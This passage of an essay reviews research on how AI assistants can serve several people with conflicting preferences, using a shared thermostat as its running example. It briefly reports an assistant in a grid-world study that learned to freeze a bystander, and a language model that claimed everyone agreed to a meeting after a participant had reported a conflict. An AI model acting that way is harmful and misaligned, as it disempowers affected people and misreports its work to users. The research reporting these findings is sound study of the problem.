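The weights w* are common to everyone, and η_i is random noise drawn from the same distribution for every teacher. The assistant aims to perform well under w*, even though perhaps no teacher has exactly those weights.

Feature matching, which reproduces the average feature counts in everyone's demonstrations, performs about as well under w* as copying a teacher picked at random each time. If the noise is small, copying a random teacher is close to the best possible, although the gap can grow in proportion to the number of features.

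The guarantee may require a lot of data. With d features and discount factor γ, the assistant comes within ε of the random teacher's total reward, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, total reward can reach about 17. The formula gives about 80,000 as the number of demonstrations needed to come within 1 point of the random teacher with 95 per cent probability. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough, but Noothigattu and colleagues have large populations in mind. They mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people.

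No method can beat the randomly picked teacher in every case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two different sets of common weights. Under either set, exactly a third of the teachers choose each of three options, so the data look the same even though the best option differs.

In easier cases, such as simulations with 500 teachers and bell-curve noise, a method designed for one-off choices reliably found the best option even when it was the least chosen of three. For example, if some teachers overdo warmth and others overdo fresh air, the method can infer that their common ideal lies in between.

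That inference is wrong if the two groups want different things. Noothigattu and colleagues exclude "wildly divergent" reward functions for this reason. They justify assuming that people are like-minded by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people's moral lapses to the grammatical mistakes of competent speakers. The analogy suits shared moral rules better than thermal comfort, because feeling cold at 20 °C is not a mistake.

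Feature matching still reproduces the average when preferences are opposed, but the average may suit nobody. Suppose the features are the time spent at 20, 22 and 24 °C. One person demonstrates 20 °C all evening and the other 24 °C. The assistant matches their average by keeping the room at each temperature for half the evening. It never sets 22 °C, even if both people would prefer that to alternating.

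### A mild majority and one cold person

Chatbots usually learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The standard method gives each option a score u and assumes that people choose option a over option b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The method looks for the scores that best fit the answers. Because each option has only one score, the method treats a disagreement between two people as one person's inconsistency.

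*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not given to the model, such as who is answering. It proves that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen answer favors it over another option, averaged over the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often.

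The Borda count can reverse the sum rule's ranking. Suppose two flatmates slightly prefer a cool room and a third has poor circulation.

| | 20 °C | 22 °C | 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two who like it cool | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| The one with poor circulation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total reward | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Borda count | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Under the sum rule, the assistant picks 24 °C. The standard method gives the three settings scores of about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so the assistant picks 20 °C. Compared with 24 °C, the first two flatmates gain 2 points each and the third loses 10. If 20 °C were a hundred times worse for the third flatmate, the flatmates would give the same answers and the assistant would still pick 20 °C.

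Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

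The Borda count ignores strength of feeling because it replaces each person's reward for an option with the option's rank in that person's ordering. This can also be an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the sum rule's ranking from comparisons alone, so better training on the same answers would not solve the problem. The flatmates would give the same answers even if the two who like it cool suffered badly at 24 °C and the third hardly minded 20 °C. An assistant could instead ask people to rate each setting, since fitting a model to ratings does recover the average reward. But this requires people to use the scale in the same way, and they could exaggerate.

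The two rankings do agree if people's departures from the average reward are random and follow the same distribution for every option. This resembles the like-minded case, in which differences between people are just noise. In the flat, this condition fails because the three rewards are much further apart at 20 °C than at 24 °C.

The ranking also depends on which options the designer includes. Suppose three people rank the settings 20, 22, 24 °C from best to worst, and two rank them 22, 24, 20 °C. The Borda count is 0.6 for 20 °C and 0.7 for 22 °C, so the assistant picks 22 °C, although a majority prefers 20 °C to either alternative. If the designer leaves out 24 °C, which is nobody's favourite, 20 °C wins by three votes to two.

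*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known weaknesses that preference learning inherits from the Borda count, including this failure to choose the option that beats every other one head-to-head. A chatbot also has no short, fixed list of possible answers, and it generates new ones as it changes during training.

### Learning a spread of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a range of values for each option instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and takes the probability that people prefer a to b as

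Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns the designer that something the model cannot observe, perhaps who is answering, makes a large difference to how good the option is.

The researchers tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model had no information about which instruction applied. The statistic r² estimates how much of the variation in value the answers explain. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for one trained on both, which correctly indicated that the combined data mixed different criteria.

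An assistant can also use the spread to be cautious, by judging each option near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how often their models rated a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The standard model did so in 25 per cent of cases, and the better of two cautious models in 13 per cent. Without the caution, the models that learned a spread did worse than the standard model, at 31 and 32 per cent. The better cautious model was 66 per cent accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

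This test used two instructions to raters, not two groups of people with opposed tastes. The method may not help the three flatmates, because a model with a mean and a spread for each setting can fit their answers almost perfectly in two ways. It can give 20 °C a wide spread and the other settings almost none, which is roughly right because 20 °C is ideal for two of them and terrible for the third. But it can fit the answers equally well by giving the wide spread to 24 °C instead. A cautious assistant would avoid 20 °C in the first case and 24 °C in the second.

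### Finding the groups behind the answers

An assistant can learn more if it knows which answers came from the same person, even if it doesn't know that person's name. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use this information in *MaxMin-RLHF* to sort people into groups, and then try to protect the worst-served group.

They first tested a single reward model, without the groups. GPT-4 played people with two contrasting sets of preferences, and the model learned from everyone's comparisons. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted each group's choices.

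| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as the ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1, which is the split among the three flatmates. At 2:1 and above, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the minimum loss a group suffers from a shared reward function increases as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

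The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each person to the model that best fits all of that person's answers, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. With 60 simulated people in two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model then trains in steps, each improving its responses for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

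In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 also acted as the judge, comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's for three different pairs of groups. The new method won 54.5 to 60 per cent of the comparisons for every group. Training with a single reward model, fitted to a 10:1 mixture of majority and minority data, gave a win rate of 54 to 56 per cent for the majority but only 45 to 46 per cent for the minority.

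However, the method learned its groups from a 1:1 mixture, so the single reward model trained on that ratio is a fairer comparison. Against that model, the gains for the second group in the three pairs were 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so even 8 points is about four answers.

The groups' wishes may also be compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80 per cent of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training with the single reward model produced positive but long reviews, whereas the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. One thermostat setting cannot meet both wishes in this way if one person wants 20 °C and another wants 24 °C.

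Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the zero point on each group's scale is arbitrary. Someone has to choose how to line up the scales before an assistant can decide which group is worst off.

Later methods, such as *APPA*, try to help neglected groups at less cost to everyone else.

Anonymous feedback, such as the votes in *Thermovote*, rules out this kind of grouping. A household is also too small for most people to have someone similar in it, so an assistant would have to learn about each person separately.

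### Assistants that know who is speaking

A language model in a group chat can read a name beside each message. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 models could use these names. Chat software normally provides a single user role, so the researchers put everyone's labelled requests into one message.

In one test, simulated colleagues gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. A chief executive might give the order to stop developing new models while an engineer asked to continue. Each person had an authority level from 1 to 10, and in a conflict the instruction from the person with the higher level took priority. The table shows how accurately five of the models carried out the right instructions.

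| Model | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Conflict made nearly every model less accurate, but the best model lost only 3 points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to depend on the model's skill, which is improving.

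In another test, the models had to find out when each person was free and choose a meeting time that suited everyone required to attend. GLM-5.3 did best, finding a valid time in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 23 per cent for the older Llama-3-70B. GLM-5.3's success rate was 85 per cent when participants gave their full availability at the start and 75 per cent when they revealed it gradually. Larger groups were harder to schedule.

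Some failures came from assuming that a person was free without asking, much as a thermostat that counts corrections treats a lack of corrections as comfort. Llama-3-70B once said that everyone agreed after a participant had explicitly reported a conflict. Unlike such a thermostat, a language model can ask, and the stronger models usually found a valid time in fewer than four rounds.

Neither test required a model to learn how much weight to give each person's wishes. Yang and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and measured how well the models followed it. They stress that their authority ranking is part of the test, not a recommendation, and that ranking people by seniority could reinforce existing inequalities. In a home, the account holder would be an obvious choice to rank first, which would give that person still more control over the heating.

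One of the three scenarios in *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) was a home shared by three housemates with different schedules and temperature preferences, such as a warm room for studying or a cooler one to save money. Each scenario contained 60 written rules and 12 conflicts, and the assistant had to produce a plan for each weekday.

A single GPT-4 agent retrieved only about half of the rules and, in its worst scenario, resolved about 30 per cent of the conflicts correctly. It might overlook the fact that one housemate wanted at most 70 degrees and another wanted 80. (The paper prints these as Celsius but presumably means Fahrenheit, so about 21 and 27 °C.)

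Lee and colleagues got much better results by dividing the work among several agents. One broke the task into questions, such as what a person's schedule was, another searched the documents for answers, and a third wrote the plan. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a single current model might do much better. The researcher who designed the scenarios also decided which answers were correct, so the scores do not measure whether housemates would have accepted the plans.

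The scenarios used different rules for conflicts. The office gave priority to client meetings, the care home served residents in alphabetical order, and the housemates were supposed to talk conflicts over. Alphabetical order is easy to check, but it would always put a resident called Adams before one called Young.

Lee and colleagues also asked 12 people to make weekly plans with the system for imaginary users. Ten thought that resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, partly because people find it draining. But one complained that the system sometimes favoured their own preferences and sometimes their roommate's, saying, "This unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around." Favouring each person in turn can be fair over time, but only if both know that the assistant is doing this and can see whose turn it is.

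### When the assistant has only one user

An assistant can identify its user perfectly and still harm someone else in the room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They focus on a bystander, a person who shares the environment but is not a principal, such as a guest in a home where the thermostat obeys only the host.

They measure the bystander's control by "empowerment", the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next:

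E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps)

Suppose the guest picks one of three temperatures at random and the room stays there. The guest's choice then carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the later temperature. If the assistant always returns the room to the host's 24 °C, the choice carries none. Empowerment does not measure comfort, so a guest who likes 24 °C would lose as much empowerment as one who doesn't.

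The experiments used a 5 by 5 grid, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals and boxes could block their way. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. It counted as disempowering the bystander if it left them with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often each type of assistant did this in 100 random layouts.

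| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant had the most power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The other assistant planned as if the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to use its power to freeze.

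Comparing the learned assistant with a random one may make the learned assistant look better in the last row. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which makes it easier to beat.

The bystander could also lose control through neglect. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but had no reason to, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A heating assistant might similarly leave a guest room cold because its user never goes there.

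Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, with equal weight, raised that empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The new objective in effect makes the assistant serve two people, and Yang, Cakmak and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about how to weight them.

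## Rules for deciding whose preferences prevail

Suppose Alice is happiest at 20 °C and Bob at 24 °C, and their assistant knows exactly how much each of them minds being away from that temperature. It has nothing left to learn about their preferences, but it still has to choose a setting. Let Alice's loss be the square of the distance, in degrees, between the room temperature T and her ideal. Bob feels discomfort more strongly, so his loss is three times the square of the distance from his:

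Alice's loss = (T − 20)²

Bob's loss = 3 (T − 24)²

The table applies the main rules that assistants and households use, openly or by default, along with a formula for bargaining. Figures are rounded.

| Rule | Setting | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | Total loss | Setting without the factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 23.0 °C | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 °C |
| Worst-off rule | 22.5 °C | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 22.0 °C |
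| Nash bargaining | 20.9 °C | 0.8 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 20.9 °C |
| Alice decides | 20.0 °C | 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 °C |
| Bob decides | 24.0 °C | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 24.0 °C |

The median rule is missing because with two people its answer depends on the default vote.

### Adding up the losses

The total loss is smallest where a slight change in temperature helps one person as much as it hurts the other. That gives 2(T − 20) + 6(T − 24) = 0, so T = (20 + 3 × 24) / 4 = 23 °C.

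A thermostat that averages people's requests follows the sum rule, perhaps without its designer realising, because the mean minimises the total squared distance from their requests. It treats everyone as equally sensitive and would choose 22 °C. The smart home that counts corrections gives more weight to whoever corrects it more readily.

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

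- Each person's ranking of the options, including gambles between them, follows expected utility theory. The person ranks gambles by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability.
- The overall ranking, which says what is better for the group, follows the same theory.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall.

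Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

A coin toss shows how the conditions exclude the worst-off rule. Suppose Alice and Bob are each comfortable only within 1 °C of their ideal. At 22 °C neither is comfortable. If a coin decides between 20 and 24 °C, each has an even chance of comfort, so both prefer the coin toss, and by the third condition it must be better overall. But if the worst-off rule compares final outcomes, it ranks the two options equally, because someone is uncomfortable in every case. If it compares people's chances of comfort instead, it ranks the coin toss above 22 °C, but also above choosing 20 °C or 24 °C for certain. Expected utility theory does not allow a gamble to be better than all of its possible outcomes.

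Some people will take the example as an objection to the theorem, because a coin toss seems fairer than giving Alice her way every time. The sum rule ranks the two equally, since one person is comfortable in either case. Greaves notes that critics such as the economist Peter Diamond have questioned whether an overall ranking must follow expected utility theory.

### Comparing how strongly people feel

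Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Expected utility theory derives a person's utility scale from their choices between gambles, and those choices would be the same if every number on the scale were three times as large. Bob's choices therefore cannot show that he minds the cold three times as much as Alice minds the heat. If his loss counts k times, the sum rule gives

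T = (20 + 24k) / (1 + k)

The answer is 21 °C if k is 1/3, 22 °C if it is 1 and 23.6 °C if it is 9. By choosing k, a designer can get any temperature between the two ideals and still claim to be maximising the total.

Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum, but defends it against a different criticism from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark: that a scale built from gambles may not measure well-being. For example, Bob might refuse a gamble on the temperature because he dislikes uncertainty, even if the worst outcome is only slightly uncomfortable. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to adopt that scale. Her reply concerns the intervals on one person's scale, so comparing Alice's well-being with Bob's still needs some other basis.

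In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) argues that people compare each other's utilities all the time, as when someone gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He attributes differences in people's tastes to their genes, education and experience. If psychologists knew the laws involved, one function V(A, R) would give the utility of situation A to anyone with personal characteristics R. Real estimates of V are rough, but Harsanyi holds that a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He expects the greatest difficulty with unfamiliar cultural pleasures, such as very esoteric abstract art, and less with the ordinary pleasures and troubles of life. Being cold at home is surely one of those ordinary troubles.

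A practical method would still need a common unit. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. An assistant might count the noticeable steps of discomfort between 24 and 20 °C for Bob and for Alice, then compare the two counts. This would favour people who notice small differences, whether or not those differences matter much to them.

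Fickinger and colleagues assume in one of their models that each person's rewards across all the options add up to 1. This assumption removes Bob's factor of three, but it gives more influence to people who are hard to please. Suppose Alice is equally happy at 20 and 22 °C and dislikes 24 °C, while Bob likes only 24 °C. Alice's rewards are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0 and 1. The sum rule picks 24 °C because Bob has only one acceptable option.

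### Protecting whoever is worst off

The worst-off rule raises the temperature as long as Bob has the larger loss and stops when the two losses are equal. That happens when T − 20 = √3 (24 − T), which gives T ≈ 22.5 °C.

The choice of rule matters most when one person is outnumbered. If nine people share Alice's preferences and Bob is the tenth person in the room, the sum rule gives 21 °C. Bob has a loss of 27 and everyone else has a loss of 1. The worst-off rule stays at 22.5 °C, where all ten have a loss of 6.4. The group's total loss rises from 36 to 64, but nobody bears a large loss so that others can avoid small ones.

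But the worst-off rule ignores the size of the majority. The setting would be the same with ninety people like Alice, and it rises if Bob becomes more sensitive. If his loss counts 25 times, the worst-off rule gives 23.3 °C and everyone else has a loss of 11. When only Alice and Bob share the room, the sum rule gives an even higher setting, 23.8 °C. A person can therefore gain under either rule by claiming to be very sensitive, although under the sum rule a large enough majority can outweigh that claim.

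Harsanyi points out that the two rules also need different comparisons between people, since the sum rule requires comparable differences in utility and the worst-off rule requires comparable levels. Suppose Bob has poor circulation, which adds a constant discomfort of 5 at every setting. The sum rule still gives 23 °C, because the constant doesn't change how an extra degree affects him. The worst-off rule raises its setting from 22.5 to 22.9 °C to compensate him for a discomfort that the thermostat did not cause. Some people would call that fair, while others would say that a heating system should deal only with temperature.

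### Bargaining from an unheated room

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining formula that does not require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Each person's gain is measured relative to what they would get without an agreement, and the solution is the option for which the product of these gains is largest.

Suppose the heating stays off until Alice and Bob agree, and the unheated room is at 16 °C. Alice's loss there is 4² = 16, and Bob's is 3 × 8² = 192. Their gains from an agreed temperature T are

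Alice's gain = 16 − (T − 20)²

Bob's gain = 192 − 3 (T − 24)²

If x is the number of degrees above 20 °C, the product of these gains is 3 (4 + x)² (4 − x)(12 − x). It is largest when x² − 10x + 8 = 0, which gives x = 5 − √17, or about 0.88. The setting is therefore about 20.9 °C.

Bob does badly because he has more to lose than Alice. She finds an unheated room no worse than one at 24 °C, so she can refuse most of what Bob wants, while almost any heating makes him much more comfortable. At 20.9 °C, another tenth of a degree would reduce Alice's gain by about 1.2 per cent and increase Bob's by about the same percentage.

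Bob's factor of three triples the product at every temperature, so the best temperature stays the same. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know whether Bob minds the cold more than Alice minds the heat.

The formula also leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) treats this as a requirement for any shared system, because people who can do better alone have no reason to join. If Alice had her own room at 18 °C, her loss there would be 4. The sum rule's 23 °C would give her a loss of 9, so she would leave.

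However, a fallback can be strong for reasons unrelated to fairness. If the room without cooling is at 28 °C in summer, the same formula gives 23.1 °C. Alice's and Bob's preferences haven't changed, but now Alice would lose more if they failed to agree. Bob could also improve his position in winter by putting a heater in his bedroom. If the heater keeps the bedroom at 20 °C, his fallback loss drops from 192 to 48, and the shared room's setting rises to 22 °C. A flatmate who can't afford a heater would get a colder living room as well as a colder bedroom.

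A partner who can switch off the heating from elsewhere has even more bargaining power. Critch adds that people have a reason to exaggerate how good their alternative is. The designer's choice of fallback can also determine the outcome. If the assistant kept the room at 20 °C until both agreed to a change, Alice would have nothing to gain from a deal, so the temperature would stay there.

### Letting one person decide

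In many homes the owner, the person who pays the bill or the person who installed the thermostat has the final say. This rule is easy to understand. The assistant doesn't have to estimate or compare anyone's discomfort, and the person in charge has no reason to exaggerate theirs. There can also be a good reason to choose a particular person, since the payer bears the cost of a warm room and the owner has to deal with frozen pipes.

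With Alice in charge, the room is at 20 °C and Bob has a loss of 48. Raising the temperature by one degree would increase Alice's loss by 1 and reduce Bob's by 21, but an assistant that obeys only Alice would not do it. Critch points out that serving one person and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak test of a shared assistant.

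The rule is also unclear, because different grounds for authority can favour different people. In a rented flat, for example, the landlord may own the boiler, one tenant may pay for the gas and another may have set up the app.

Limiting the authority of the person in charge can prevent the worst results. If that person can only choose a temperature from 21 to 23 °C, Bob's loss can't exceed 27 and Alice's can't exceed 9. Someone still has to set the limits, but can do it once, with everyone present.

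### Compromise or taking turns

Alice and Bob could also take turns, with the room at 20 °C one evening and 24 °C the next. Whether that is better than a steady 22 °C depends on how their discomfort grows as the room gets further from the temperature they prefer. The table gives each person's average loss, without the factor of three.

| How discomfort grows | Steady 22 °C | Alternating 20 and 24 °C |
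|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance | 4 | 8 |
| In proportion to the distance | 2 | 2 |
| Zero within 1 °C of the ideal, 1 beyond it | 1 | 0.5 |

With squared losses, the 22 °C compromise is better for both. One evening 4 °C from their ideal gives each person a loss of 16, while two evenings 2 °C away give a total of 8. Restoring Bob's factor of three makes his average loss per evening 12 under the compromise and 24 under alternation, so he still prefers the compromise. With narrow comfort bands, 22 °C satisfies neither person, while alternating satisfies each half the time.

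If discomfort grows as the distance raised to a power p, the compromise is better when p is more than 1, and taking turns is better when p is less than 1.

Turn-taking looked better by one measure than by another in the simulated house with three occupants because the two measures correspond to differently shaped losses. The share of satisfied steps counts every gap outside the comfort band equally, while predicted mean vote (PMV) depends on the size of the gap, so the two measures favour different rules.

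With narrow comfort bands, the sum rule doesn't favour taking turns. If one person is comfortable at 20 °C and the other at 24 °C, keeping the room at 20 °C every evening gives the same total as alternating. The worst-off rule doesn't favour alternating either if the assistant applies it to one evening at a time, because somebody is uncomfortable at every setting. It favours alternating only when the assistant adds up each person's discomfort over many evenings, as some of the controllers with satisfaction records do.

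Before choosing between a compromise and a rota, the assistant has to learn how each person's loss grows with distance from their preferred setting. Corrections are poor evidence of this. If Bob turns the heating up from 22 °C, the assistant learns that he wants more warmth, but not how much worse 20 °C would be. In Kane and Sharma's thermostat data, people who wanted a change four times as large made it about twice as quickly. If the speed of a correction measured discomfort, p would be about 0.5 and taking turns would be better. But people may act slowly for many reasons, such as watching a film, and 20 °C could be far more unpleasant than their speed suggests.

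It would work better for the assistant to ask Alice and Bob separately whether they would rather have 22 °C every evening or 20 and 24 °C on alternate evenings. They could answer without putting a number on their discomfort. If they disagreed, the assistant would have another conflict to settle, but their answers would show what it is.

Turns also have to be long enough for the room to change temperature. If a thermostat switched between 20 and 24 °C every few minutes, a slow heating system would keep the room somewhere in between, and Alice and Bob would get the compromise that the rota was meant to avoid.

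### When people disagree about the facts

Two people who share an assistant may differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences. Under some conditions, both will want the assistant to give more weight to the person whose beliefs turn out to be right.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which a robot sees the colour of a cake and then divides it between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

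If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake. Above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake whatever the colour, and below 1/3, it gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people an expected 27.

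The weights have to change with what the robot observes. Critch proved that under any Pareto-optimal policy, person i's weight after the observations o is proportional to

w_i × P_i(o)

where w_i is the person's starting weight and P_i(o) is the probability that the person gave to those observations in advance, given the robot's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores only 20. The policy must also use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

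Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake divided into squares. The first principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The second believed that one move in five would fail and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first principal's beliefs gave those eight successes a probability of 1, and the second's gave them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's relative weight had risen about sixfold.

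When the agent's first move failed in a slippery world, the preferences of the principal who had been certain of success immediately lost all weight, and no later observation could restore it. Complete certainty is therefore very risky for a principal under this scheme.

In the flat, Alice and Bob might disagree about whether leaving the heating on low all day costs more than heating the rooms only in the evening. Alice is 90 per cent sure that all-day heating will raise the bill, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will lower it. The assistant tries all-day heating for a month, reads the bill, and then chooses a temperature for the living room. Suppose both have ordinary squared losses and equal starting weights, and that the bill doesn't affect how warm they like the room.

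The assistant chooses 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 24 = 20.4 °C if the bill goes up and 23.6 °C if it goes down. Each person expects an average loss of 1.44, compared with 4 at a steady 22 °C, so both would agree to this policy.

Alice and Bob agree to the policy only because each expects the other to lose, but they can't both be right. Whichever way the bill goes, the winner's loss is 0.16 and the loser's is about 13, for a total of about 13, compared with 8 at 22 °C. Similarly, the people in the cake example end up with a total of 30 instead of 40.

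This is a reason to give less weight to their agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that trade based on different tastes is generally desirable because tastes cannot be wrong, but that when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, someone may be mistaken. They propose that an option should count as better for everyone only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify each person's preference. The cake bet fails this test because Alice should accept it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object similarly to the third condition of Harsanyi's theorem, arguing that people deserve deference about their tastes but not about their factual beliefs.

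Being good at predicting bills also has nothing to do with needing warmth. If Bob is wrong about the boiler, it seems unfair to keep him cold for it. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper doubted that people would accept such a policy, since they often seem to prefer a fair result to one that is Pareto optimal but unfair to them. The reviewer also thought people might be unable or unwilling to describe their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

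The person whose preferences lose out may not keep to the agreement. In the frozen-lake test, the losing principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that someone in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation. If Bob lost out in a shared flat, for example, he could override the thermostat.

The theory also assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic when one person has information the other lacks. If Alice has read the boiler's manual, she could show it to Bob before they bet on the bill. Once the bill arrives, the assistant can use it to correct its estimate of heating costs without giving Alice more say over the temperature.

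## What counts as acceptable performance for each person

The sum rule sets Alice and Bob's room to 23 °C, which is 3 °C warmer than Alice likes. Whether that is good enough for Alice depends on what she compares it with. There are five possible tests, and an assistant can pass some and fail others.

- Comfort standard: conditions stay within a fixed range for each person, such as a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5.
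- No-loss test: nobody is worse off than they would be without the assistant.
- Sole-user test: nobody loses more than a set amount compared with having the assistant to themselves.
- Even-treatment test: over weeks or months, nobody fares much worse than the others.
- Way-of-life test: the assistant does not change how people live in ways they do not want.

### What building standards promise

Building designers mostly use a comfort standard. The international standard converts the PMV into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) with the formula

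PPD = 100 − 95 e^(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At a PMV of 0, the formula predicts that 5 per cent of people will be dissatisfied, so it never predicts a room that satisfies everyone. The figure rises to about 10 per cent at a PMV of ±0.5, 26 per cent at ±1 and 77 per cent at ±2. As Cheung and colleagues explain, the index counts people as dissatisfied only if they would vote at least 2 points from neutral. Someone who feels slightly cool every day therefore counts as satisfied.

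The main American standard, Standard 55, comes from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers. A revision of the standard (ASHRAE, 2022) defines a satisfactory environment as one that more than 80 per cent of occupants find satisfactory. Designers can comply by keeping the predicted mean vote (PMV) between −0.5 and +0.5 and meeting other limits, such as those on draughts.

The formula implies that at least 90 per cent of people will be satisfied within that band. ASHRAE reports that only about 80 per cent were satisfied in field studies. Draughts and a lack of personal control may explain some of the difference. The revision deleted an older table that listed fewer than 10 per cent of people as dissatisfied.

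### How often the PMV is right about one person

Cheung and colleagues found that the PMV correctly predicted 34 per cent of individual votes overall and 25 per cent in homes. Even when it predicted "neutral", only 43 per cent of people voted neutral. When it predicted "cool", 11 per cent of votes matched, which is worse than guessing at random among the seven categories.

The PPD was no more accurate when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from the PMV. Where the PMV was neutral, people voted conditions unacceptable about a quarter of the time, compared with the 5 per cent the formula predicted. Where the PMV predicted cold or cool conditions, people voted them acceptable about three-quarters of the time.

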